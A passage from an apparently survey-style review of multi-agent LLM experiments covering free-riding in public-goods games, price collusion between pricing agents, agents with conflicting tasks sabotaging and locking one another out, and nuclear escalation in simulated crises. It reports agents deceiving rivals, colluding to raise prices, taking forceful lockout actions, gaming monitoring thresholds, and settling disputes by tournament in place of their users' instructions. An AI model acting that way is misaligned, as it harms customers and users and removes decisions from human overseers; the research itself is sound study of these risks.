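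A shared lake tempts agents to take too much, while a public-goods game tempts them to give too little. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave each of seven agents 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. Each agent decided how many tokens, *c*, to put into a common pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the *N* members of the group:

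payoff = (20 − c) + 1.6 × (total contributions) / N

If all seven agents are in one group, each token an agent contributes brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.23 to that agent. Each agent ends a round with 32 tokens if all give everything and 20 if all give nothing. If six give everything and one gives nothing, the free-rider ends with about 47 and the others with about 27.

Before contributing, each agent chose to join one of two groups. Members of one group received extra tokens to reward or punish each other, and each token spent could add 1 to another member's payoff or subtract 3. Members of the other group could not reward or punish each other.

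Four ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, never free-rode, which the study defines as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Two early OpenAI reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, free-rode often, o1-mini in 69% of cases and o1-preview in 51%. Groups of o1-mini agents also earned less, about 40 tokens per agent per round compared with 48 for GPT-4o. One o1-mini agent wrote that nothing in the group without sanctions would induce others to contribute, so giving nothing maximised its payoff.

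That explanation is correct game theory for one round. It is also nearly correct for this experiment, because the software gave agents new labels every round and none could recognise and punish an earlier free-rider. The assumption that the agent should maximise its own tokens is less obvious, since the instructions specified no goal.

The evidence that reasoning itself caused the free-riding is mixed. A later reasoning model, o3-mini, free-rode in 7% of cases with low reasoning effort, 0% with medium and 30% with high. O3-mini at high effort and o1-preview had only one run each because of their cost, and all the reasoning models came from OpenAI.

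Rehm's study offers a cleaner comparison because the same eight models played with and without extended reasoning. In the lake that could feed only four, reasoning raised the number of groups that avoided starvation from 1 in 40 to 11 in 40, and all eleven did so by reducing their membership. The effect varied by model. Groups running on Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted an average of 10.4 rounds without extended reasoning and 2.8 with it. Reasoning seems to help when the group's needs are hard to work out, but it may hurt when an agent can use it to profit at the group's expense.

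The models also enforced contributions differently from people. People who played the original version of this game gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o gave no punishments at all. Llama-3.3-70B still matched the human contribution level, at 18.7 tokens compared with 18.3, but its agents were all copies of a cooperative model, so there was hardly anyone to punish. It is unclear whether they would protect themselves against a determined free-rider, and the greedy newcomer in GovSim is a reason to doubt it.

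### Strangers, copies and broken promises

All these experiments put copies of one model together, but a company's purchasing agent will mostly deal with agents that other people built. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) addressed this gap by testing whether agents entered in the Concordia contest could carry cooperation over to new situations. A strategy that does well among its own copies can fail this kind of test because it may depend on partners that interpret every move the same way.

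Agents playing against copies of themselves can all defect together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports that agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their total score. Anthropic gives no figures for this experiment, so the result is a qualitative observation.

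This can happen when an agent plans to cooperate for most of the game and then defect just before its partner does, expecting 5 points for that round. If the partner runs on the same model with much the same history, it is likely to have the same plan, so both defect in the same round and get 1 point each. In principle, similarity could have helped these agents, because two players certain to make the same move can only get 3 points each or 1 each, and so should prefer to cooperate. The agents evidently didn't take this into account.

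Communication supported cooperation in GovSim, but it also lets agents mislead one another. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tests for such deception in a game where players build industry and armies, attack their neighbours for resources and draw on a common biosphere, and everyone loses if the biosphere runs out. Agents can announce their next attack, and in some versions they have explicit permission to lie about it. The experimenters also deceived the agents by telling them that green energy would restore the biosphere, when it only slowed the damage.

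Agents made deceptive announcements even without permission to lie. Permission made deception more frequent, mainly through bluffs and diversions rather than direct betrayal. Announcements lowered the risk of extinction, although they didn't stop the fighting. When agents could see their neighbours' resources, they attacked more often, but more of the biosphere survived. Depletion slowed when agents had a record of which neighbours had kept their word, and when they could see how much of the biosphere remained.

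It is hard to say how much of this is lying, because an agent that announces one attack and carries out another may have meant to mislead or may have changed its plan. Either way, the damage is the same for a partner that relied on the announcement.

### Selection across generations

In the experiments so far, the agents have kept the same instructions throughout. In practice, people replace agents that perform badly and copy those that perform well. A population can therefore become more or less cooperative even if no model changes, because the strategies that earn more become more common.

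Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied this process with a donor game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in random pairs for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent decides how much to give, and the other receives double that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor. A donor can see what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round gave in the round before, and so on up to three rounds back.

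Cooperation here has to rest on reputation, which biologists call *indirect reciprocity*. An agent gives because others will treat it better for having given. Suppose a gift costs the donor *c* and is worth *b* to the recipient, and the donor knows the recipient's record with probability *q*. A rule of giving only to those with a good record can then keep out free-riders if

q × b > c

When gifts double in value, *q* has to exceed one half. But the rule is vulnerable because, when everybody gives, an agent that gives to anyone does just as well as one that checks records. If indiscriminate givers take over, free-riders can return. More robust rules distinguish between refusing a generous agent and refusing a stingy one, which requires knowing how the recipient's earlier partners had behaved.

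After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents received the survivors' strategies and scores as advice, and each wrote a modified strategy. This continued for ten generations. If donors ignore reputation, an agent that gives nothing receives as much as anyone else and keeps it all, so its strategy spreads. But generosity can be more profitable when donors give less to stingy agents.

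Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models from 2024. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three runs but not in the other two. Gemini 1.5 Flash gained little, and several of its runs improved for a while before collapsing. GPT-4o, the best performer in GovSim, became less cooperative in all five. In sample strategies, a GPT-4o agent's opening gift fell from 20% of its resources in the first generation to 6% in the tenth, while a Claude agent's rose from 40% to 62%.

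How much the first generation gave may have determined which Claude populations succeeded. In the three successful runs, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation doesn't develop if initial giving is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish that such a threshold exists, but the result fits the folk theorem, since the same game and the same model led to both good and bad outcomes.

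It is less certain that selection caused the changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to shift all strategies in one direction when it rewrites them, cooperation will rise or fall over the generations no matter which agents survive. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility and propose testing new agents against a fixed population, which would separate the two causes.

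When donors could see earlier behaviour from only one round back instead of three, Claude's gains shrank and Gemini's disappeared. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which studies a similar game, analyses when public gossip can supply this kind of information and give self-interested agents a reason to help one another.

In another version of the donor game, a donor could punish a recipient by spending some of its own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude populations did somewhat better with this option, though they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% and became much poorer, while GPT-4o changed little. The threat of punishment may have kept Claude agents generous, but results varied so much between runs that the improvement could also be due to chance.

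Vallinder and Hughes compare the break between generations to users switching to a better-performing agent or a developer changing an agent's prompts. Their experiment did not test gradual replacement or populations containing several models, and real deployments would involve both. Selection may favour collusion as readily as cooperation that people want.

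## Price collusion between agents in repeated markets

Two sellers that both keep their prices high are cooperating much like two players in the prisoner's dilemma, but their cooperation counts as collusion because customers pay for it.

### How repetition can hold a price up

In *Bertrand competition*, sellers of the same good set prices at the same time, and the seller with the lowest price gets the whole market. If several tie for the lowest price, they share it.

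Suppose three sellers each pay $10 per unit, and 90 customers a round will buy at any price up to $20. If all three charge $20, each sells 30 units and makes a $300 profit. If one drops its price to $19.99, it sells all 90 units and makes almost $900. Sellers have the same incentive to undercut each other at any price noticeably above $10, so in a single round competition drives the price down to cost, even with only two sellers.

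Now let the game repeat. Let π be the whole market's profit at the high price and *n* the number of sellers. Every seller charges the high price until someone undercuts, and from then on they all sell at cost. This is the same permanent retaliation as in the prisoner's dilemma, so the same condition on δ, the weight on the next round, applies: δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). The reward *R* for cooperating is now π/n a round, the temptation *T* is practically all of π, and the payoff *P* once everyone sells at cost is 0. The high price therefore survives if

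δ ≥ (π − π/n) / π = 1 − 1/n

For a high price to last, the probability δ of another round must be at least 1/2 with two sellers, 2/3 with three and 7/8 with eight. With *n* sellers, each must expect at least *n* − 1 more rounds, because undercutting gains a seller the other *n* − 1 shares today but loses it its own share in every later round. Like the folk theorem, this condition shows when a high price can last but not whether sellers will arrive at one.

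Most of the experiments use a milder form of price competition in which the products differ slightly, so the seller with the higher price loses only some of its customers. Several of them share a set-up with two sellers, where each unit costs 1 to produce. The competitive price is 1.47, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is 1.92, which a single owner of both firms would charge.

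### Explicit and tacit collusion

Collusion is *explicit* when sellers agree on it in words, as when two managers fix prices over dinner, and *tacit* when they reach it only by watching and responding to one another's prices. Customers can end up paying the same either way, but competition law treats the two very differently. Ghaemi explains in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* that antitrust enforcement traditionally needs evidence of an intentional agreement. When two pricing agents each respond to a public price list, there may be no such agreement between the agents or between the firms that deployed them.

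Older pricing software could collude only tacitly, whereas language models can negotiate in plain English if they have a way to exchange messages. A logged message proposing a minimum price looks much like the evidence prosecutors want. It would still be unclear whether two programs can make an agreement on behalf of owners who never asked for one.

### From trained pricing programs to language models

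The modern evidence begins with *Q-learning*, a method in which a program keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price it could set, given the prices in the last round. The program sometimes tries random prices, though less often over time, and updates the table with the profits it earns. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which such programs competed with one another and consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts with a limited period of low prices, then gradually returning to the high ones. The result held despite differences in cost and demand, changes in the number of sellers and several kinds of uncertainty.

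Sceptics doubted that firms would use such programs, because they need long and costly training and a clever competitor can exploit them. Language models need no training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise its user's long-run profit. It received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and it wrote notes for its own use in the next round. It had no information about the demand formula or about whether its rival was a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices, yet they quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

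Fish and colleagues tried two wordings of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One reminded the agent that a seller with a lower price than its competitor will usually sell more, and prices averaged about 1.69, roughly halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The other told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability, and prices were considerably higher, in some runs above the monopoly price. Few people reading the two prompts would guess that one is so much worse for customers. GPT-4 also answered, when asked, that it would not help users collude, so several merchants could check with the model, act in good faith and still overcharge.

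Instructing agents to prefer early profits to later ones made practically no difference to the average price, which was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it. The instruction amounts to a lower discount factor δ, which should work against collusion.

The experimenters tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up by rewinding runs to an early round, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and letting it choose again. Over 3,024 such trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Notes that recommended undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. The fear therefore changes what the agent does, but only slightly, and the agents seldom wrote about price wars unprompted (239 of 88,419 sentences).

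In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first wording. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about 22% above the competitive level.

### Private channels and public price lists

Anthropic ran Bertrand games with three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each sought its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One agent had already written in round 1 that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

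The first result is explicit collusion by any definition. The second is harder to judge, because Bertrand competition also produces identical prices when it works. Customers got the best possible deal if the agents all charged 10.00, but not if they all charged 15.00. Anthropic describes the matching prices as collusion but doesn't give the prices, the number of runs or the models.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, do report price levels. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and could not communicate. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long horizon:

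| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |

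With four or five sellers, the high price mostly disappeared, as the condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/n suggests. Three sellers raised prices further above the competitive level than two did, which the condition doesn't predict, although they took longer to do so. The row on price data is relevant to policy because an agent that cannot see its rival's past prices has trouble noticing a price cut and so cannot credibly threaten to punish one. Keppo and colleagues connect this to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage over sellers sharing information. A difference in model size hardly mattered, since the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

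### Telling collusion from parallel pricing

A seller may charge too much because it has misread the market, and two sellers that make the same mistake look like a cartel. Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that what distinguishes a real cartel is enforcement, meaning that a member that undercuts the others ends up worse off because they retaliate. The derivation above assumes such enforcement, since every seller drops its price to cost after the first cut.

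The test copies a running market, including each agent's history and the random numbers still to come. In the copy, the experimenters force one agent to cut its price by 10% for a single round, then let both versions run on. Any systematic difference in the rival's later prices comes from the cut. For example, if both agents charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 in the next round has matched the cut in full, which scores 1. A rival that only maximises its current profit would also lower its price a little, scoring between 0.29 and 0.44. A response counts as punishment only if it scores above that baseline and the cut does not raise the profit of the agent that made it.

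Q-learning programs like those of Calvano and colleagues scored 1.3, and they lost money when they cut the price. Of nine language-model agents that had instructions but no market training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it scored 1.01. It reached cartel-like prices in only 2 of 8 runs, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues found that an agent's price tends to follow its rival's price from the round before, and they read this as a sign of reward and punishment. Tran and Yu weakened that evidence by finding the same pattern in an agent instructed to care only about the current round, which has no reason to punish anyone. What agents write is no better as evidence of punishment. Open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but none of them retaliated when they had cause to in the test.

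Another check is to multiply every amount of money by ten. This doesn't change the incentives, so an agent that reasons about the market should also multiply its prices by ten. In six of seven tests of open models, prices moved relative to the competitive and monopoly levels, which suggests that the agents favored particular numbers.

The clearest demonstration used a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which Tran and Yu trained by trial and error against two scripted rivals, one that always copied the agent's last price and one that kept undercutting it. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit, so an observer with only a record of prices and profits could not have told them apart. The pairs differed in how one copy responded when the other was forced to cut its price by 10%.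 The agent trained against the copying rival ignored the cut, which made cutting profitable, while the agent trained against the undercutting rival matched it in full, which made cutting lose money. The matching result is fragile, because it appeared in only four of nine training runs and small cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

Keppo and colleagues think regulators should look at outcomes, whether or not anyone enforces the price, because high prices hurt customers either way. They point out that nobody can read the minds of human executives either. That is a fair argument for acting on high prices, but the right action depends on whether the agents enforce them. If two agents overcharge out of habit, a newcomer can undercut them and keep the customers it wins, and changing the prompt may be enough to bring prices down. If they retaliate, the newcomer faces a price war. The forced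 cut can help regulators choose a remedy, but it requires a market that someone can copy. For agents already in use, an auditor would have to build a replica or compare similar markets, which would give less precise results.

### Fines for dividing a market

In *Cournot competition* sellers choose quantities, and the price falls as their total output rises. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used a version with two firms and two products, taken from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues. One firm can make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and for the other firm it is the reverse. If the firms together make *Q* units of a product, it sells for

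P = 100 − Q/2

When each firm maximizes its profit given what the other makes, it produces about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only its lower-cost product, and produces 60 units of it, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. Economists call this *market division*. Firms can do it without an explicit agreement, since each only has to avoid making the other's product.

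Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried to prevent collusion with a *governance graph*, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in (active, warned, fined or suspended), what moves it from one state to the next and how it can return to good standing. Ordinary code, not a language model, checks output every round for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%. Each agent sees a notice of its status before choosing quantities.

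The fines should deter collusion if

p × S ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the probability that the monitoring leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected cost of that sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, Δπ is $356 a round. If the monitor caught half of all collusion, a 35% fine on $1,800 would be too low, because half of $630 is only $315. A 75% fine would be enough.

The experiment had 90 runs with the graph, 90 with no rules and 90 with a written ban on collusion in the prompt. Each run got a grade from 0, for no evidence of collusion, to 4, for severe collusion. The average fell from 3.1 without rules to 1.8 with the graph, a difference of 1.28 standard deviations, and severe cases fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Collusion fell in all six combinations of models. The written ban had no reliable effect, with an average of 3.0 and severe collusion in 44% of runs.

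Such bans may sometimes work. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents got a worse grade with the ban (3.6) than without it (2.9), but Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion when setting prices.

A bigger problem is that the fines and the grades depend on the same measures, namely how far one firm dominates each product and how unevenly each firm splits its output. Agents could therefore get good grades just by learning to keep those measures within bounds. The governed runs average about 0.63 on the standard concentration index, which for two firms ranges from 0.5 (an even split) to 1 (a monopoly). The rules allow a fined firm to recover at 0.65 or below. Agents aiming for that limit would produce roughly this average, but the runs varied too much for the average to prove that they did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues themselves warn that agents may game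 fixed thresholds, and that two firms without contracts or private information are a narrow test.

The grades also don't measure whether customers pay more. In the 2024 experiment, agents often settled at about 80 units of a product from one firm and 5 from the other. This market is thoroughly divided, but the formula above gives a price of $57.50, lower than under competition. In the 2026 runs without rules, the two firms together earned $79,829 per run. Competing firms would earn that much in about 28 rounds, so if the runs were longer than that, the two firms would have earned more by competing. The graph clearly changed how the agents divided production, but it is much less certain that it saved customers money.

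### Few sellers and simple demand

In real markets, new sellers enter, products change and customers shop around, while most of the experiments have two or three sellers and a demand formula that never changes. Firms also differ in their software, data and time horizons, and each of those differences lowered the price in experiments by Keppo and colleagues. Most of the experiments may therefore have been run under the conditions most favourable to collusion.

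Markets with few sellers are common. A town may have two petrol stations, and an air route may have three carriers. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, prices stayed above the competitive level even when demand fluctuated at random, when one product was better than the other, or when the two agents had different prompts. Prices can sometimes stay high with five sellers too. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms kept prices above the competitive level, even though ordinary profit-seeking responses would have reached the competitive outcome within six steps. The paper interprets this as evidence of intentional collusion, but it shows only that the firms could have reached the competitive outcome. Finding out whether they were punishing one another would require forcing one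 firm to deviate and observing how the others respond. Real sellers may also be able to communicate, and agents in a vending-machine simulation by the company Andon Labs used communication to collude.

The reply is convincing for small local markets in which everyone uses similar agents, but weak for markets with dozens of different sellers, unless the agents can talk to each other. Field evidence is consistent with this. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing software at German petrol stations raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. Those stations used older software, though, and firms started letting language models set prices too recently for much public data to exist.

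## Conflict between agents with incompatible tasks

Some pairs of tasks cannot both succeed. If one agent is told to rewrite a company's program in the language Rust and another is told to rewrite the same program in Go, at most one of them can finish. Conflict between them could leave the company without a working program, so both agents still have something to lose from it.

### How a clash of tasks turns into a fight

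Suppose the Rust agent installs its version and starts testing it. Ten minutes later, the Go agent removes that version and runs a Go version in its place. The Go agent has only done its job, but the Rust agent has no record of that job in its history and can observe only that someone removed its work.

The Rust agent reinstalls its version and adds a small program that restores it whenever it disappears. This step is defensive, but it looks like an attack to the Go agent, whose own version now disappears within seconds of every installation. If the Go agent responds by disabling the restoring program, the Rust agent has its first real evidence of interference.

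The agent can't correct the mistake by watching more removals of the Rust version, because a saboteur and a colleague with conflicting orders would both remove it every time. It would learn far more by sending a message to ask what the other side is trying to do.

A simple model shows when such a quarrel grows. Let x₀ be the severity of the first hostile act, and suppose each agent answers with *r* times the other's last move. After *n* further moves the severity is

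xₙ = rⁿ x₀

After ten moves, the severity is about 14 times its starting level if r = 1.3, and about 3% of it if r = 0.7. The model only illustrates the logic, and its numbers do not come from the experiments below.

An agent can have an *r* above 1 without being aggressive. If it intends to match each move exactly but judges every move to be 30% more hostile than it was, its *r* is 1.3. When the two agents' values differ, their product determines whether the quarrel grows. If one agent has an *r* of 1.3 and the other 0.7, each exchange multiplies the severity by 0.91, and the quarrel slowly dies out. If the second agent's *r* is 0.8, the product is 1.04, and the quarrel grows even though that agent is trying to calm it.

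Incompatible tasks also produce fresh provocation, because each agent keeps undoing the other's work just by doing its own. If this adds a fixed amount *g* at every move, then

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ + g

When *r* is below 1, the severity settles at g / (1 − r) instead of falling to zero. With r = 0.7 and g = 1, it settles at about 3.3. Restraint can therefore contain the conflict, but someone has to resolve the contradictory instructions to end it.

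### Three copies and one backend

Anthropic tested this situation in August 2026, after seeing similar behaviour in real deployments. Each run used three copies of one Claude model on separate virtual machines. A fourth machine held an application's backend (its server-side code), written in Python. Each agent had to move the backend to a different language, and none had any information about the others at the start. Each model had 120 four-hour runs.

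Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another while protecting their own work, and their methods became more aggressive over time. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own software. One agent running on Mythos Preview noted that locking the others out was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

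Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by *force* if an agent locked the others out, by *passivity* if all but one refused to continue, and by *truce* if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining runs never settled.

Of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or went unresolved, with dozens unresolved for each model. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. Anthropic suspects that the older models did worse because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to achieve.

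With 120 runs, chance can account for only a few points of the 98%. The larger problem is that agents can do serious harm before they reach a truce. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then later reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic reports that agents running on these models often succeeded in locking others out before they resolved the conflict, and it warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster. On a live system, customers could have lost service during the lockout. A test should therefore record the most severe action in each run as well as the ending.

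Passivity is hard to grade too. An agent that stops when it discovers a contradiction may be doing what its user would want. But if it stops without telling anyone, the most stubborn agent gets its way. Users who notice this may come to prefer stubborn agents.

All three agents in a run used the same model, so the 98% figure only covers how Mythos 5 deals with copies of itself. It might do worse against an agent that responds to every conciliatory move by escalating.

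### Truces and the tournament

In many of the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left written apologies and explanations alongside the code, removed their harmful software and asked for a human to intervene. This response corrects the mistaken belief that started the fight and lets people choose the language.

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter themselves by proposing and running a tournament to compare how well the application performed in each language. The Rust agent looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral but that Rust would probably win. It reminded itself in its reasoning not to "be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded the backend to the Rust agent and dropped their users' instructions.

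This worked well as a way to stop a fight. Unlike the fishing companies' agents, these agents found a way to commit to a deal, and the losers honoured it.

The truce served the losing users less well. A user might want a backend in Go because her staff know how to maintain it, which a performance test doesn't measure. She never agreed to stake her project on a contest, and her agent had no evident authority to do so for her, so from her point of view the truce resembles collusion.

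No outcome could have satisfied all three users, so somebody's instructions had to fail. The objection is that the agents decided whose. They could have run the same comparison and sent the results to their users, who would then have had useful evidence and kept the choice. Anthropic presents the tournament as an example of agents gaining autonomy in a way that reduces human oversight. It counts any resolution that all the agents accept as a truce, so the 98% doesn't show how often people kept the decision.

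### Simulated international crises

Researchers have also studied escalation by having agents play the leaders of rival states. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight nations over 14 days. The study compared five models that newer ones have since replaced, and all eight agents in a run used the same model. Each day, an agent could take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and send any number of messages. A separate model summarised the consequences, much like Concordia's game master.

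Each model had ten runs in each of three scenarios. One began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no incident. The study gave each action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for maintaining the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. On this scale it takes 30 de-escalating actions to cancel one nuclear strike. The results for the scenario with no incident were:

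| Model | Average escalation score | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.15 at the start to 26.02 at the end. Scores rose on average for every model in every scenario, but most of the increases were not statistically significant. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn. Military capacity grew steadily with all the models, and Rivera and colleagues interpret this growth as an arms race.

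GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training in following instructions and avoiding harm. Its high rate of nuclear strikes is weak evidence about strategy, because its stated reasons were often nonsense. It once gave the opening text of *Star Wars* as its reasoning and then proposed peace talks. But the gap between the two models suggests that much of GPT-4's restraint came from the later training.

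In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models take the roles of two nuclear powers in longer games. Each pair of models among GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each agent assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time.

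The agents chose from a ladder of 30 options, which they saw only as verbal descriptions. The software gave each option a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for an all-out nuclear attack. Tactical nuclear use started at 450 and threats of a strategic strike at 850.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached strategic threats. No agent chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest choice any agent made was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear moves.

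Agents did not reliably de-escalate when they recognised an escalatory spiral. One Claude agent, playing against a copy of itself, wrote that the two sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral". It then ordered multiple tactical nuclear strikes, reasoning that backing down would teach every rival that pressure worked. In another game, against Gemini, Claude described the same kind of spiral and chose to de-escalate.

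Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, its median peak was 175, which corresponds to moving nuclear weapons forward. In games with one, it was 900. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one.

### How much comes from the script and the rules

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games like these provide evidence about language models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Panda and Reddie find the escalation unsurprising because published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on ending a war or tolerating defeat. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on threats being believed. A model trained on these texts may reproduce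 their emphasis. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible, but confirming it would require knowing more about how the models work.

The wording of Payne's scenarios gives their argument some support. The instructions for one scenario state that the side that strikes first will probably survive and that failing to act first means certain destruction. Another scenario ends with the words "all options must be considered". A Claude agent justified its boldness by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. Gemini described its own "intuitive with bravado" style as a deliberate tool, but that phrase comes from the profile of the leader it was playing.

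Payne replies that each model played both leaders and that the same briefings led to very different behaviour. This is a good answer to the claim that the script determined the outcome, but the script could still have made every model more aggressive.

The rules also rewarded escalation, since territory shifted towards the side that escalated more and a large enough lead won the game. An agent that was behind at the deadline had nothing to gain from restraint. Conceding usually meant losing territory, which makes the complete absence of concessions less puzzling than Payne finds it.

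Another rule simulated accidents. Whenever an agent chose an action at the nuclear level, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. A forum post titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower option (valued at 950 in one game and 725 in the other) and an accident raised it to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

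The post also points out that the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11% of its actions. This is compatible with the 95% figure, which is a share of games rather than actions. An average game had about 31 actions, so if each had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one. Choices within a game are not independent, but the calculation shows how a fairly rare action can appear in nearly every long game.

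Rivera and colleagues tested the effect of wording by trying seven changes to the set-up with three of their models. In one version they told the agents that they were in a simulation with no effect on human lives, and in another they removed the nations' goals. None of the changes significantly affected a model's average escalation score, although a test with ten runs per version could easily miss a moderate effect. Removing the goals did significantly reduce GPT-3.5's violent and nuclear actions.

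Anthropic's software experiment is less open to this criticism. Its agents had a programming task, with no enemy to play and no national survival at stake, and they still concluded that they were under attack. But the experimenters chose tasks that contradicted each other, so the results don't show how often deployed agents will encounter such contradictions.

### What comparisons between models can show

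When every model receives the same briefings and rules, the wording alone cannot explain why one escalates and another doesn't. In Payne's scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini reached a peak of 850 within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going above 125, the level at which a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. The contrast between Mythos 5 and Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's experiment is informative for the same reason and rests on far more runs.

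However, a ranking from one scenario may not hold in another. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline but lost all three games with a deadline. Even though the reversal was complete, six games are too few to be sure of it, for the same reason as in Zheng and colleagues' smaller experiment.

The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, as Payne acknowledges, so time pressure may not be the only cause. GPT-5.2's peaks in individual games ranged from 125 to 450 when there was no deadline. They ranged from 450 to 725 in a dispute over mineral rights, which had a deadline but no threat to the nation's survival, and from 725 to 1000, including the accidents, in the two scenarios that had both. Both the deadline and the stakes seem to matter, although GPT-5.2 played each deadline scenario only twice.

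Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time limit as well as the scenario and the opponent. The theory of repeated games also predicts less restraint when both sides know which turn is last.

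## How two agents drift or loop in long conversations

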